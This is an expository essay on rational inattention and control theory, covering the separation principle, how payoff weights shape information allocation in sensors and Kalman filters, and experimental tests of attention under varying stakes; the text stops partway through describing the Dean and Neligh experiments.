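# Rational inattention and payoff-dependent perception: how goals shape what an agent knows

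## Estimation, control and the price of information

Rational inattention is a theory of how agents choose what to learn when they cannot take in everything. The economist Christopher Sims proposed it in papers of 1998 and 2003 to explain why people and firms react slowly to news they could easily look up. Its main prediction is that an agent with limited attention should learn most about the things where mistakes would greatly reduce its payoff. A payoff is the numerical value of an outcome to the agent (a loss is a negative payoff), and the agent's goal is the whole payoff function.

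This conflicts with how engineers often build control systems. They use one part to estimate the state of the world and another to decide what to do about it, and they design the first without asking what the second is for. For one important class of problems they lose nothing by doing so, and the reason also shows what has to change before a goal can shape what an agent knows.

### Two parts that can ignore each other

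A household thermostat does almost no estimation. It compares the thermometer reading with the setting and turns the furnace on or off. An autopilot that holds an aircraft at a fixed altitude must estimate the altitude, because altimeter readings are noisy and gusts move the aircraft between readings. It needs an *estimator*, which turns observations into beliefs about the state of the world, and a *controller*, which turns those beliefs into actions.

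Suppose the autopilot predicts an altitude of 3,000 metres, with a standard deviation of 20 metres. The altimeter, whose error has a standard deviation of 10 metres, then reads 3,030. The Kalman filter, the standard estimator for such problems, moves the estimate part of the way towards the reading. The fraction it moves, called the gain, is the variance of the prediction divided by the sum of the two variances, here 400/(400 + 100) = 0.8. So the new estimate is 3,024 metres, and its standard deviation falls to about 9 metres.

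That calculation does not depend on the purpose of the flight, so a survey crew and an airline should both use a gain of 0.8 to estimate altitude. They will want different controllers, however. The survey crew needs to stay within a few metres of its altitude and will want a controller that corrects the 24-metre error hard, while the airline cares about fuel and comfort and will want a gentler one.

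The *separation principle* generalizes this result. In certain control problems, engineers can design the estimator and controller independently and the pair will still be jointly optimal. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, start from the classical setting. The state *x* evolves linearly under the control *u*, with Gaussian noise, and the observation is a linear function of the state plus more noise. The cost is the expected total over time of *x*′*Qx* + *u*′*Ru*, where the matrices *Q* and *R* set the weights on deviations and control effort. The best control is then the Kalman estimate of the state multiplied by a matrix *K*, the controller's gain. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference*, write out the equations for this gain and the filter's. The filter's gain depends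 only on the dynamics, the observation matrix and the noise, while the controller's gain depends only on the dynamics, *Q* and *R*.

The goal still affects the expected cost, which Georgiou and Lindquist rewrite as a sum of three parts. One is fixed. Another penalises any gap between the control and *K* times the estimate, which the controller brings to zero by setting them equal. The third is the accumulated value of tr(*K*′*RK*Σ), where Σ is the covariance of the estimation errors. This is the added cost of not knowing the state exactly, and it depends on the goal through *K* and *R*, which weight some errors more heavily than others. But the controller cannot alter Σ, and the Kalman estimate is the mean of the state given the data, which minimises every quadratic measure of error at once, so the same filter serves the survey crew and the airline equally well.

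Georgiou and Lindquist complain that much of the early literature assumed that the controller cannot alter Σ, a claim that needs a proof. Observations depend on past controls, so a nonlinear controller might conceivably extract more information from the data than a linear one. This difficulty arises in continuous time, though not in the usual discrete-time version, and they rule it out for feedback loops that have a unique solution for every possible path of the noise.

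The result also depends on five conditions that Baltieri and Buckley list: linear dynamics and observations, white Gaussian noise, known noise covariances, a quadratic cost, and knowledge of every force acting on the system. They illustrate the last with a simulated block on a frictionless surface. From five random starts, the classical controller brings the block to rest at the target. When they add a force that the controller's model omits, the block drifts away and the estimates of its motion become inaccurate. The error comes from the filter's model of the world, and the filter still does not depend on the cost weights.

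The list omits the assumption that matters most for rational inattention, that the sensor is fixed and its information is free, probably because engineers build it into the statement of the problem. They take the sensor's matrix and noise level as given. If a designer had to pay for precision and could choose how to allocate it, Σ would become a choice, and *K*′*RK* would give the value of reducing each error, so the best sensor would depend on the goal.

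*Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) covers a weaker kind of separation, in which the estimator passes on a full probability distribution over states, given everything observed so far, and the controller acts on that distribution. An agent can keep this two-step arrangement even if its designer had to consult the goal to choose the sensor. So when someone claims that separation fails, it matters which kind they mean.

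The question also matters in psychology and neuroscience, where researchers have used the Kalman filter as a model of perception and its partner, the linear-quadratic regulator, as a model of movement. Baltieri and Buckley argue that the familiar view that perception and action are nearly independent modules strongly resembles the separation principle. If so, that view may also rest on the principle's assumptions, including the assumption that sensing is free.

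### Measuring information

Putting a price on information requires a unit to measure it in. Suppose an aircraft may have ice on its wings. The *prior* is the probability of ice an agent assigns before looking, say one half, and the *posterior* is the probability it assigns after looking. By Bayes's rule, the posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by how much more likely the observation is with ice than without it. If a detector gives the right answer nine times in ten, an alarm is nine times as likely with ice as without, so odds of 1 to 1 become 9 to 1 and the posterior is 0.9.

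Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is. For probabilities *p* it is minus the sum of *p* log₂ *p*, in bits. The prior of one half has an entropy of 1 bit. After either answer from the detector, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, with an entropy of about 0.47 bits. The expected reduction is 0.53 bits, and this is the *mutual information* between the ice and the detector. In symbols,

I(X;Y) = H(X) − E[H(X|Y)],

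where H is entropy and the last term is the average uncertainty that remains about X once Y is known. For Gaussian quantities the calculation is shorter still: take the logarithm of the ratio of the standard deviations before and after. The altimeter reading above, which cut 20 metres to about 9, carried 1.16 bits.

Mutual information does not measure how important the information is. A detector equally reliable about whether the coffee in the galley is still warm would also supply 0.53 bits, if both answers were equally likely beforehand. So if every bit has the same price and an agent still prefers some bits to others, the preference must come from its payoffs.

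### Sims's limit on attention

Economists had long known that prices, spending and other economic quantities respond to events with a lag, and had modelled the lag with the cost of changing a price, the cost of adjusting plans, or delays in the arrival of news. In *Rational Inattention*, Sims (2006) looks back on his two earlier papers and explains why he found these models unsatisfactory. To match both the slow, smooth responses of one variable to another in the data and the considerable, less smooth randomness in each variable, they needed elaborate schemes that were hard to connect to observation or intuition. He also notes that most people meet far more relevant information every day than they act on.

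Sims instead treated a person as a communication channel with a finite capacity, which Claude Shannon had defined as an upper limit on the mutual information between a channel's input and output. In *Implications of rational inattention* (2003), he showed that if actions can depend on observations only through such a channel, the limit acts much like an adjustment cost or noisy data. This can happen even when the information is free and complete, so a saver may have every share price on a screen and still act on hardly any of them.

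Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in their review *Rational Inattention*, set out the resulting problem in its general form. The agent has a prior over states *x*. It first chooses what kind of signal to receive, then receives one, updates by Bayes's rule, and takes an action *y*. It makes the first choice so as to maximise

E[U(y,x)] − λ I(x;y),

the expected payoff minus an information cost. The number λ is the price of a bit, and a cost proportional to mutual information in this way is a *Shannon cost*. Sims's 2003 version had a hard ceiling on information instead of a price, in which case λ measures what a little more capacity would be worth to the agent.

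The agent may choose any signal, which distinguishes the theory from earlier models in which people acquire information of a kind that the modeller has specified. Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that an optimal agent therefore never receives two different signals that lead to the same action, because distinguishing them would take attention without changing what it does.

Sims gives an example in which a person's goal changes the shape of their remaining uncertainty. The person doesn't know exactly how much wealth they have and must decide how much to spend now and how much to leave for later. If the payoff is the logarithm of spending in each period, the ideal is to spend half. When information is costly, the person's belief about their wealth, given the amount spent, centres roughly on twice that amount, with a long tail above. If the payoff is instead linear and later spending counts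 for less, the ideal is to spend everything at once, and the only danger is spending more than there is. This person needs to know only the minimum their wealth could be, and uses no capacity to learn anything else. Given the amount spent, their belief about what remains is a distribution that is highest at zero and falls exponentially. With either payoff, people save more on average when information is more costly.

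Slow responses by themselves are weak evidence for rational inattention. Luo and Young (2014) compare it with older "signal extraction" models, in which noise of a fixed size comes from outside, and agents react slowly in both. The models' predictions differ when something changes that should make the agent redirect its attention. Sims warns that bits are a poor measure of what it costs to find things out by investigation. A clinical trial, a focus group about packaging and a step outside to check for rain each yield one bit if the odds beforehand are even, but they take very different amounts of money and effort. A Shannon cost is meant for information that is already at hand but that the agent has limited capacity to use.

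### How a goal can reach a belief

So far, the goal has affected which signal the agent chooses, while beliefs still follow Bayes's rule. This *allocation effect* works through the *encoder*, the stage that decides which features of the input the agent keeps and how precisely. Control theorists call it the sensor. To enforce Bayes's rule, the formal problem requires the agent's posterior, averaged over all the signals it might receive, to equal its prior. The agent can choose to remain ignorant about unwelcome possibilities, but it cannot expect the signal to make it more hopeful.

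An *inference effect* is a change in what the agent believes from the same evidence. Wishful thinking is one kind. The aircraft's autopilot would show it if it received the reading of 3,030 metres and shifted its estimate towards 3,000 because 3,000 was the target.

Some theorists build this in on purpose. Active inference is a theory of brain function in which perception and action both reduce the mismatch between predictions and sensations, and the predictions can encode the agent's goals. Baltieri and Buckley apply it to their sliding block. The block's internal model contains an imaginary spring that pulls it to the target and an imaginary damper that slows it down. The goal is therefore part of a belief about how the world works, and that belief is deliberately false so that the block goes where its designers want. In their simulations, this design copes with the unmodelled force that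 the classical controller could not handle. This shows that such a design is possible and sometimes useful, but not that brains use it.

An outside observer can easily confuse the two effects. If two people read the same report and come away with different views, one of them may have distorted the evidence, or they may have read different pages. Observers seldom know what information each reader took in, so they usually can't tell which happened.

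Either effect can alter an agent's *world model*, its internal representation of the state of the world and how it changes. A *goal trace* is a property of a world model that would have been different if the goal had been different. The comparison has to hold the surroundings and the available observations fixed, since an aircraft sent to a different altitude will have a different estimate of its altitude. By this standard, the imaginary spring and the saver's sharp knowledge of the floor are goal traces, but the gain of 0.8 and the 9-metre uncertainty are not.

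Three questions apply whenever a goal seems to have shaped what an agent knows. The first is where, if anywhere, the division between estimation and control fails. The goal may have changed the encoder or the beliefs the agent forms from a given signal. If it changed only the action, the division still holds.

Another question is how good the evidence is. A theorem holds under its assumptions, and an experiment may support less than its theory claims. Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that any model with noisy signals predicts random mistakes, and most models of costly information predict that people respond more accurately when the stakes rise. Only some finer patterns, such as an exact logit form for the choice probabilities, depend on the Shannon cost. A laboratory result can therefore show that attention follows payoffs without showing whether attention has a price per bit.

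Someone who examined the agent's knowledge could in principle infer its goal from the goal trace, but not always, because different goals can leave the same trace. Multiplying every payoff and the price λ by ten does not change what the agent in the formula above attends to. Neither does adding a bonus for sunny weather, which the agent cannot influence. Ordinary records of choices have a related weakness, because they mix up what people want with what they perceived. *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (Caplin, 2016), a survey of the field, starts from this problem. Someone who passes over the better of two products may prefer the other one, or may never have noticed the difference.

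## A linear controller that pays for its information

The autopilot described above had an altimeter of fixed quality, so its goal could not affect how well it knew its altitude. Suppose an autopilot is uncertain about both its altitude and its sideways distance from the planned track, and can learn about them only through a channel of limited capacity. It has to divide the capacity between them, and the best division depends on how much errors in each matter to its goal.

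### Two quantities and two bits

Let the two quantities be independent and Gaussian, and measure each in units that give it a prior variance of 1. Once the autopilot has used its information, a variance of *v*₁ remains for altitude and *v*₂ for sideways position. The loss is a weight times the squared error in each, so the expected loss is

*w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂.

Cutting a Gaussian quantity's variance from 1 to *v* takes ½ log₂(1/*v*) bits, so each bit cuts the variance to a quarter of its previous value. With 2 bits in total, the autopilot can reach any pair of variances whose product is 1/16, provided neither is above 1.

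The pair is best when moving a little capacity from one quantity to the other no longer reduces the total loss. A given small amount of information shrinks either variance by the same percentage, so it reduces the loss in proportion to *wv*, the loss that the quantity is still causing. If altitude is causing more loss than sideways position, moving capacity to altitude reduces the total loss until *w*₁*v*₁ equals *w*₂*v*₂. Each variance is then *c*/*w*, where *c* is this common value.

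There is one exception. Information cannot make the autopilot more uncertain than it was at the start, so if *c*/*w* is larger than the prior variance, the autopilot spends nothing on that quantity. The full rule is

*v*ᵢ = min(prior variance of *i*, *c*/*w*ᵢ),

where *c* takes whatever value makes the bits add up to 2. Fulton (2017), in *Mechanics of linear quadratic Gaussian rational inattention tracking problems*, proves the rule for any number of quantities. Engineers call this kind of solution reverse water-filling.

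| Weights (altitude, sideways) | Remaining variances | Bits | Loss | Loss with one bit each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4, 1 | 1/8, 1/2 | 1.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 16, 1 | 1/16, 1 | 2, 0 | 2 | 4.25 |
| 64, 1 | 1/16, 1 | 2, 0 | 5 | 16.25 |

With weights of 4 on altitude and 1 on sideways position, the autopilot uses three times as many bits on altitude and does better than it would with an equal split. At 16 to 1, it uses no bits on sideways position. Raising the altitude weight to 64 doesn't change the information it has, so an observer couldn't tell from the variances alone whether the weight was 16 or 64.

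The autopilot neglects its sideways position here because its capacity is fixed. If it could use any number of bits at a price of λ each, *c* would be λ/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72λ, whatever the weights. At the price where it uses exactly 2 bits with weights of 4 and 1, *c* is one half. If the weight on altitude then rises to 16, the autopilot uses one more bit, which reduces the variance of its altitude to 1/32 and leaves its estimate of its sideways position exactly as accurate as before. Fulton finds the same contrast between fixed capacity and a constant price in general. So if people stop noticing one thing when another becomes more valuable, they are probably short of capacity, since a constant price per bit would give them no reason to stop.

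Prior uncertainty matters as much as the weights, because the allocation of information depends only on the product of weight and prior variance. In Fulton's example, one agent cares equally about three quantities with prior variances of 1.5, 1.4 and 0.8. Another agent has a prior variance of 1 for all three quantities but gives them weights of 1.5, 1.4 and 0.8. Both agents divide their information in the same way.

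The goal also affects how the autopilot forms beliefs. To end with variances of 1/8 for altitude and 1/2 for sideways position, the autopilot needs readings with error variances of 1/7 and 1. Bayes's rule then moves the altitude estimate 7/8 of the way to its reading and the sideways estimate half of the way. Swapping the weights would swap these gains. In the classical problem, the gain was 0.8 for every goal because the altimeter was always the same.

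### Caring about a combination

Goals often depend on several quantities together. Suppose an aircraft has two fuel tanks, the amounts in them are independent with a variance of 1 each, and the pilot cares only about the total. If the pilot can receive only one bit of information, it should all be about the total, whose variance then falls from 2 to 0.5. The variance of the difference between the tanks stays at 2. The pilot's estimate of each tank then has an error variance of 0.625, and the two errors have a correlation of −0.6, because if one tank holds more than the pilot thinks, the other probably holds less.

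A pilot who cared only about the balance between the tanks would use the bit to learn about the difference between them. The uncertainty about each tank would again be 0.625, but the correlation between the errors would be +0.6. So an agent's goal can affect how its errors are correlated without affecting how well it knows each quantity.

Fulton credits Sims with the observation that an agent tracking a sum will choose negatively correlated errors, and shows how to handle the general case. One can always replace the original quantities with combinations of them for which the prior uncertainty, the losses and the information costs are all separate. The simple rule then applies to each combination. In most cases, therefore, the common shortcut in economic models of giving people a separate signal about each underlying quantity cannot reproduce what an unrestricted agent would choose to know.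 Fulton's later paper, *Choosing what to pay attention to* (2022), applies less restrictive methods to a monopolist selling in several markets and an investor choosing among several assets.

### The control problem

The agents so far have only had to estimate things, using weights they were given. A controller repeatedly acts on its estimates, so how much an error matters depends on what the controller does because of it. Information also stays useful over time. For example, an autopilot with an accurate estimate of its altitude now will have a better estimate a second later.

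Tanaka, Mohajerin Esfahani and Mitter (2015), in *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information*, solve this problem for the linear, quadratic and Gaussian systems of the classical separation principle. The state follows

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *Ax*ₜ + *Bu*ₜ + *w*ₜ,

where *A* describes how the state changes if left alone, *B* describes how the control *u* moves it, and *w* is a Gaussian disturbance with covariance *W*. As before, *Q* and *R* are the weights on deviations and control effort. Tanaka and colleagues set an upper limit *D* on the average cost per step and look for the controller that stays within it while using the least information.

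They measure information by *directed information*, which is the sum over time of

I(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ; *u*ₜ | *u*₁, …, *u*ₜ₋₁).

Each term is the information that the current control provides about the states so far, beyond what the earlier controls already provided. Ordinary mutual information between the full histories of states and controls would be the wrong measure here, because controls also affect the state. If a controller acted at random without observing the state, its controls would have high mutual information with the states that followed, but the directed information from states to controls would be zero.

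If a sensor must send its readings to the controller as binary strings, the directed information per step is a lower bound on their average length. Tanaka and colleagues report that a suitable code exceeds this bound by at most 1 bit plus about 0.75 bits for each dimension of the sensor's output. They acknowledge that it is largely unknown whether other definitions of data rate would lead to the same conclusions.

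In their main case the controller could in principle see the whole state, so the sensor they design partly serves to discard information. They call it a virtual sensor, since it may be a computation instead of a physical instrument. This is close to Sims's setting, in which all the share prices are on the screen and the saver has to decide which to take in.

### Controller, sensor, filter

The design has three steps, and their order matters. In the long-run version of the problem, every matrix below is constant over time.

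The designer starts with the controller. As in the classical problem, the control is a gain *K* times the estimated state, with

*K* = −(*B*′*SB* + *R*)⁻¹*B*′*SA*.

The matrix *S* determines how much cost a deviation will add from now on under the best control, which is *x*′*Sx* if the state is now *x*. The formula contains the dynamics and the cost weights but not the sensor, the disturbances or the limit *D*, so a controller with perfect information would use the same gain.

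The designer then works out what an estimation error costs. If the estimate is wrong by *e*, the control is wrong by *Ke*. This wastes effort, which *R* penalises, and pushes the state to the wrong place, which *B*′*SB* penalises. The expected extra cost is *e*′Θ*e*, where

Θ = *K*′(*B*′*SB* + *R*)*K*.

Θ therefore has the same role as the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ in the static example, but the goal and the dynamics determine it, so it doesn't have to be specified separately. It resembles the matrix *K*′*RK* from the continuous-time problem, with an additional term because in discrete time a wrong control acts for a whole step before the controller can correct it.

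With Θ in hand, the designer chooses the sensor. Let *P* be the covariance of the errors just after a reading and *P*⁻ = *APA*′ + *W* their covariance just before the next one. The designer chooses *P* to minimise the information per step,

½ log₂ det *P*⁻ − ½ log₂ det *P*,

while keeping tr(Θ*P*) + tr(*WS*) within the limit *D*. The term tr(Θ*P*) is the cost of estimation errors, and tr(*WS*) is the cost of disturbances, which remains even with perfect information. As before, a reading cannot increase uncertainty, so *P* may not exceed *P*⁻ in any direction. This is a semidefinite programme, a type of optimisation problem over matrices that computers can solve efficiently.

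The solution determines the sensor. Its readings are *y* = *Cx* + *v*, where *C* picks out the combinations of state variables to measure and the noise *v* has covariance *V*. The designer chooses *C* and *V* so that

*C*′*V*⁻¹*C* = *P*⁻¹ − (*P*⁻)⁻¹.

The right-hand side is the precision that each reading has to add. If this precision is zero in some direction, the sensor does not measure that direction.

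The Kalman filter comes last, with the usual gain *L* = *P*⁻*C*′(*CP*⁻*C*′ + *V*)⁻¹. This gain depends on *C*, *V* and *P*⁻, all of which the designer chose using Θ, although *Q* and *R* do not appear in the formula.

For example, suppose altitude and sideways position drift independently, and the next second's error in each is the current error plus the control plus a disturbance of variance 1. For sideways position, squared error has a weight of 1 and squared effort a weight of 2. For altitude, both weights are four times as large. Multiplying both weights by four doesn't change the best way to correct a drift, so the controller's gain is −½ for each, and it corrects half of the estimated error every second. But *S* is 8 for altitude and 2 for sideways position, and Θ is 4 and 1, so an error in estimating altitude counts four times as much.

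Suppose the autopilot can use 1.45 bits per second. The best plan uses 0.95 for altitude and 0.5 for sideways position. The altitude readings then have a noise variance of 0.5, the remaining error variance is about 0.37, and the filter's gain is about 0.73. For sideways position, the corresponding values are 2, about 1 and about 0.5. The penalty for estimation errors is 2.46 per second, compared with 2.89 if the autopilot divided the bits equally. The two drifts follow the same physics and have the same controller gain, so the two filters differ only because of the goal.

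The altitude variance is only about 2.7 times smaller, whereas the static rule would have made it four times smaller. New disturbances degrade a precise estimate proportionally more than a rough one, so keeping an estimate precise over time takes more information than making it precise once.

### What kind of separation survives

Tanaka and colleagues call their result a sensor-filter-controller separation principle. They also write that the sensor must be designed jointly with the other parts because the importance of information depends on the task. The two statements concern different things, so they don't conflict.

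An optimal agent can consist of three separate parts, which are a linear sensor, a Kalman filter and a controller that treats the filter's estimate as if it were the true state. The designer can work out these parts in sequence without going back. The controller's gain does not depend on the sensor, so an engineer could design the controller without knowing how good the sensor would be. The sensor depends on the cost weights through Θ, so designing the best sensor requires knowing the goal. The filter, in turn, depends on the sensor.

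Tanaka and colleagues point out that this does not follow directly from the classical principle, which applies to a sensor given in advance. Once the sensor is chosen, the principle still guarantees that the Kalman filter and the usual controller are the best way to use its readings.

Beliefs remain Bayesian, so two autopilots with different goals would form the same beliefs if they received the same readings from the same sensor. This is a pure case of the allocation effect, and estimation cannot be separated from control at the encoder.

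The same paper also covers a controller that cannot see the whole state and has to rely on a physical instrument of fixed quality. The best design begins with an ordinary Kalman filter that uses every reading from the instrument, and whose gain depends only on the dynamics and the noise. A virtual sensor then compresses this filter's estimate, and a second Kalman filter reconstructs what it can for the controller. The goal affects the estimate's precision only from the compression onward, because the problem penalizes only information that reaches the control. If it also penalized the use of the instrument's readings, the goal would affect the earlier stage too.

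An agent that tracks a single quantity with a fixed capacity has no choice about how to allocate that capacity. Luo and Young show that the capacity alone then determines the filter's gain, which is ½ at half a bit per step, whatever the agent's goal. With several quantities, the agent's preferences help determine the noise, the remaining uncertainty and the gain.

Their one-quantity case also suggests a partial test of whether an agent chooses its own noise. In the sideways-drift example above, the reading noise has a variance of 2 and the gain is ½. If the variance of the disturbances doubles and the instrument is fixed, the gain rises to about 0.62, because the readings are now more informative relative to the prediction. If the agent has a fixed capacity of half a bit, its noise variance doubles too, and the gain stays at ½. If the agent incurs a constant penalty per bit, the best noise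 variance in this example depends only on that penalty and on how heavily errors are penalized, so it stays at 2 and the gain rises to about 0.62. The test can therefore detect a fixed capacity, but it cannot distinguish an agent with a constant penalty per bit from one with a fixed instrument.

### How attention changes over time

Economists have developed their own solutions to the dynamic problem, partly to learn what happens while an agent is still adjusting to a change. In *Multivariate Rational Inattention*, Miao, Wu and Young (2022) also use a three-step procedure and semidefinite programming, and analyse both the steady state and the path towards it. In three economic models, some of their results differ qualitatively from earlier ones that relied on stronger restrictions on the signals.

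Maćkowiak, Matejka and Wiederholt (2018) prove in *Dynamic rational inattention* that when an agent chooses just one number at each moment, its best signal is one-dimensional. This signal typically puts some weight on every element of the state, rather than only giving a noisy reading of the best current choice. That is because a variable that doesn't matter to today's choice can still help to predict tomorrow's best choice. So the goal's influence on what an agent knows may reflect what the agent expects to need later.

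Afrouzi and Yang (2021), in *Dynamic Rational Inattention and the Phillips Curve*, show that an agent ignores a dimension of the state when the marginal value of information about it, including its value in later periods, is less than the price of a bit. They apply this result to firms that set prices and need to track their costs. If a central bank becomes less strict about inflation, the firms' environment becomes more uncertain and their knowledge goes out of date faster. In the model, the firms at first stop learning about their costs, since new knowledge would not last. Once their uncertainty has grown enough, they start learning again, at a higher rate than before.

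Afrouzi and Yang fit the model to American data and find that it can account for up to a 75 per cent decline in the slope of the Phillips curve, the relation between inflation and slack in the economy. This is fairly weak evidence about attention, because economists have several other explanations for the decline and the model does not measure what firms know. The environment also changes here while the firms' goal of making profits stays the same, so someone looking for traces of goals would have to be careful not to read the change in attention as a change in what the firms want.

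### An example with four dimensions

Tanaka and colleagues illustrate their method on a system with four state variables and randomly generated dynamics. They set both *Q* and *R* to the identity matrix, so that all deviations and all controls count equally, and then vary the cost limit. A limit of 33 requires 6.133 bits per step and a sensor with three outputs, a limit of 40 requires 3.266 bits and two outputs, and a limit of 80 requires 1.602 bits and one output. These counts exclude outputs with less than 0.1 per cent of the strength of the strongest.

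As the limit rises, the most precise measurement remains nearly the same weighted combination of the four variables, with noise variances of 0.029, 0.208 and 1.775 in the three sensors. The less valuable measurements become noisier and then disappear, much as the sideways position did at a ratio of 16 to 1. Here, though, the agent stops measuring whole combinations of variables, which need not correspond to anything an engineer would have thought to measure.

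The example varies how much cost the designer will tolerate but keeps the goal the same. It therefore shows that limiting an agent's information more tightly simplifies what it tracks, but it doesn't show that different goals lead to different sensors. The theorem, in which Θ depends on *Q* and *R*, and small cases such as the two drifts above support that second claim. Neither is evidence about actual animals or machines, which may not be optimal.

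The information rate in the example never falls below 1.169 bits per step, however much cost the designer tolerates. Deviations in some directions of the system grow by themselves, and the controller needs at least that much information to keep them bounded. This minimum depends only on the growth rates in *A*, not on the cost weights, so we can't infer anything from it about the agent's goal beyond keeping the system stable.

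### When information is free

As the price of information falls to zero, the agent's remaining uncertainty disappears, and so does the goal's effect on what it knows. In the static example each variance is *c*/*w*, and *c* goes to zero with the price. The altitude variance stays a quarter of the sideways variance, but both shrink to zero, so the difference between them does too. In the control problem, the cost approaches tr(*WS*), the lowest that a controller with perfect information can achieve. For the two drifts this is 10 per second, compared with 12.46 with 1.45 bits.

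If the controller depends on a fixed physical instrument, some uncertainty remains even when processing carries no penalty. The compression stage then need not discard anything, and its output approaches the ordinary Kalman estimate. This recovers the classical separation principle, under which one filter is best for every goal.

### Where the assumptions matter

Tanaka and colleagues also show that nonlinear sensors and controllers can't do better than linear ones. Their proof takes an arbitrary controller and replaces the joint distribution of its states and controls with a Gaussian one that has the same covariances. A quadratic cost depends only on means and covariances, so the replacement doesn't raise the cost. With Gaussian disturbances, it doesn't raise the information either. Because the system is linear, some linear controller with Gaussian noise can produce the new distribution.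 It is therefore enough to search over linear sensors, for which the classical result gives the filter and the controller.

Without a quadratic loss, no single matrix Θ would usually weight errors correctly in every state. A pilot who only has to avoid the ground needs to know the altitude precisely when flying low but needs little precision when flying high, so the best sensor would change with the state. Without linear dynamics, a controller might steer the system to places where it is easier to observe, so the control would depend on the sensor as well as the sensor on the control.

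The Gaussian assumption also simplifies the problem. Afrouzi and Yang explain that the agent in a general dynamic problem has to choose among whole probability distributions, but here it only has to choose among covariance matrices. A Gaussian reading reduces uncertainty by the same amount whatever its value, so a designer can plan the sensor's precision before any data arrive.

*Linear quadratic approximation of rationally inattentive control problems* (Miao and Zhang, 2023) replaces problems outside this class with nearby linear-quadratic ones and applies the approach to five economic examples. Such an approximation would miss cases like Sims's saver with the linear payoff, whose remaining uncertainty is far from Gaussian.

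## Attention under changing stakes: laboratory choices and job applications

The theory behind the autopilot describes what an optimal agent would do. To test whether people behave similarly, experimenters mostly use simpler decisions, in which someone chooses among a few options and is clearly right or wrong. Rational inattention makes exact predictions about these choices. Some of those predictions are false, but the general idea that people attend more when they have more to gain from it holds up fairly well.

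### From the price of information to choice probabilities

Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay solved the agent's problem in 2015 for a Shannon cost and any list of options. In the form that Maćkowiak and colleagues give it, their solution makes the probability of choosing option *i* in state *x*

*P*(*i*|*x*) = *P*(*i*) exp(*U*(*i*,*x*)/λ) / Σⱼ *P*(*j*) exp(*U*(*j*,*x*)/λ).

This is a version of the logit rule, which economists have long used to describe partly random choices. The ordinary logit depends only on payoffs, but here each option also has a weight *P*(*i*), which is how often the agent chooses it on average over all the states. The agent's optimisation determines these weights, and an option that looks good before any investigation gets a large one. Because the rule uses natural logarithms, λ is now measured per nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

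Suppose a person has to say which of two equally likely states holds, and wins a prize *r* for being right. The two weights are then equal and cancel out. If the person is right with probability *q*, a little more accuracy is worth *r* per unit and costs λ ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) per unit. This cost is zero for someone who is guessing and grows without limit as *q* approaches 1. The person should stop where the two are equal, so that the odds of being right are

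*q*/(1 − *q*) = exp(*r*/λ).

Doubling the prize therefore squares the odds. If a prize of *r* gives 75 per cent accuracy, the odds are 3 to 1. A prize of 2*r* makes them 9 to 1, or 90 per cent, and 3*r* makes them 27 to 1, or about 96 per cent. Caplin and Dean (2013), in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, use this case to show that a person's accuracy at one known prize determines λ and therefore their accuracy at every other prize.

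The weights matter when one state is more likely than the other. If the prize is still the one that gave 75 per cent accuracy, but state 1 has a probability of 0.6, the optimal agent answers "state 1" 70 per cent of the time. It is right 87.5 per cent of the time when state 1 holds and only 56 per cent of the time when it doesn't. Yet whichever answer it gives, the probability that the answer is right is still 0.75. If the prior for state 1 reaches 0.75, the agent stops looking and always answers "state 1".

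The model's boldest prediction is that if each of the agent's options pays the same in two states, the agent must choose in the same way in both, however different they look. This follows because the state enters the formula only through the payoffs. For example, if people see a screen with 100 red and blue balls and win a prize for saying correctly whether more than half are red, they should make as many mistakes with 51 red balls as with 60.

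To see why, suppose 51 and 60 are equally likely and someone makes more mistakes with 51. If they instead made mistakes at the average rate for both numbers, they would win just as often and save the cost of learning which of the two was on the screen. Mark Dean, Andrew Caplin and John Leahy proved in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior* (2022) that only the Shannon cost produces both this indifference to everything except payoffs and a second property. The second property is that small changes in the prior do not change the posteriors, as in the example with 0.6.

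If people worked like this, it would be much easier to infer their goals. Their mistakes would depend on their payoffs, their priors and how hard it was to get information, but not on what the world looked like.

### Two tests that need no cost function

When the Shannon rule fails, people may be allocating their attention badly, or they may be allocating it well under a different attention cost. Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, distinguish these possibilities using two conditions from earlier work by Caplin, Dean and Daniel Martin. Testing either condition requires a record of how often a person chose each option in each state. Ordinary choice data lack this, but experimenters can collect it because they set the state themselves.

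*No improving action switches* means that people make the best use of whatever they learned. Take all the occasions on which someone chose option *a*. If they would have earned more by choosing *b* on every one of them, they misused their information. In a task with two equally likely states and the same prize for either right answer, the condition is

*P*(*a*|1) ≥ *P*(*a*|2),

where *a* is the right answer in state 1. People must choose *a* at least as often when it is right as when it is wrong.

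*No improving attention cycles* concerns which information people gather for which problem. Suppose someone does the task for a low prize *r*ₗ with accuracy *q*ₗ, and for a high prize *r*ₕ with accuracy *q*ₕ. They could have swapped, looking as carefully for the low prize as they did for the high one and the other way round. The swap uses the same two lots of information, so it has the same total cost whatever the cost function is. It must therefore not raise their total winnings:

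*r*ₕ*q*ₕ + *r*ₗ*q*ₗ ≥ *r*ₕ*q*ₗ + *r*ₗ*q*ₕ.

This simplifies to (*r*ₕ − *r*ₗ)(*q*ₕ − *q*ₗ) ≥ 0, so accuracy must not fall when the prize rises. With more than two problems, the same must hold for every cycle of swaps among them.

Caplin and Dean proved that choices are optimal under some information cost if and only if they satisfy both conditions. The tests take the payoffs as known, but economists can also use them in reverse to learn about unknown payoffs.

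### An option that makes looking worthwhile

Dean and Neligh ran four experiments with students at New York University and Columbia. On each round, a student saw 100 red and blue balls and chose among options whose payoffs depended on how many were red. The students knew beforehand how likely each number of red balls was. With no time limit, they could have counted the balls and been right every time, but very few did. Hurrying did not let them go home early, because everyone had to stay until the last student finished. Their mistakes therefore reflect how much effort they were willing to make more than how well they could see.

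When a test depended on the size of the reward, Dean and Neligh paid students in points, each of which raised the chance of winning a fixed sum by one percentage point. This way, a student's attitude to risk doesn't affect how much better 40 points are than 20.

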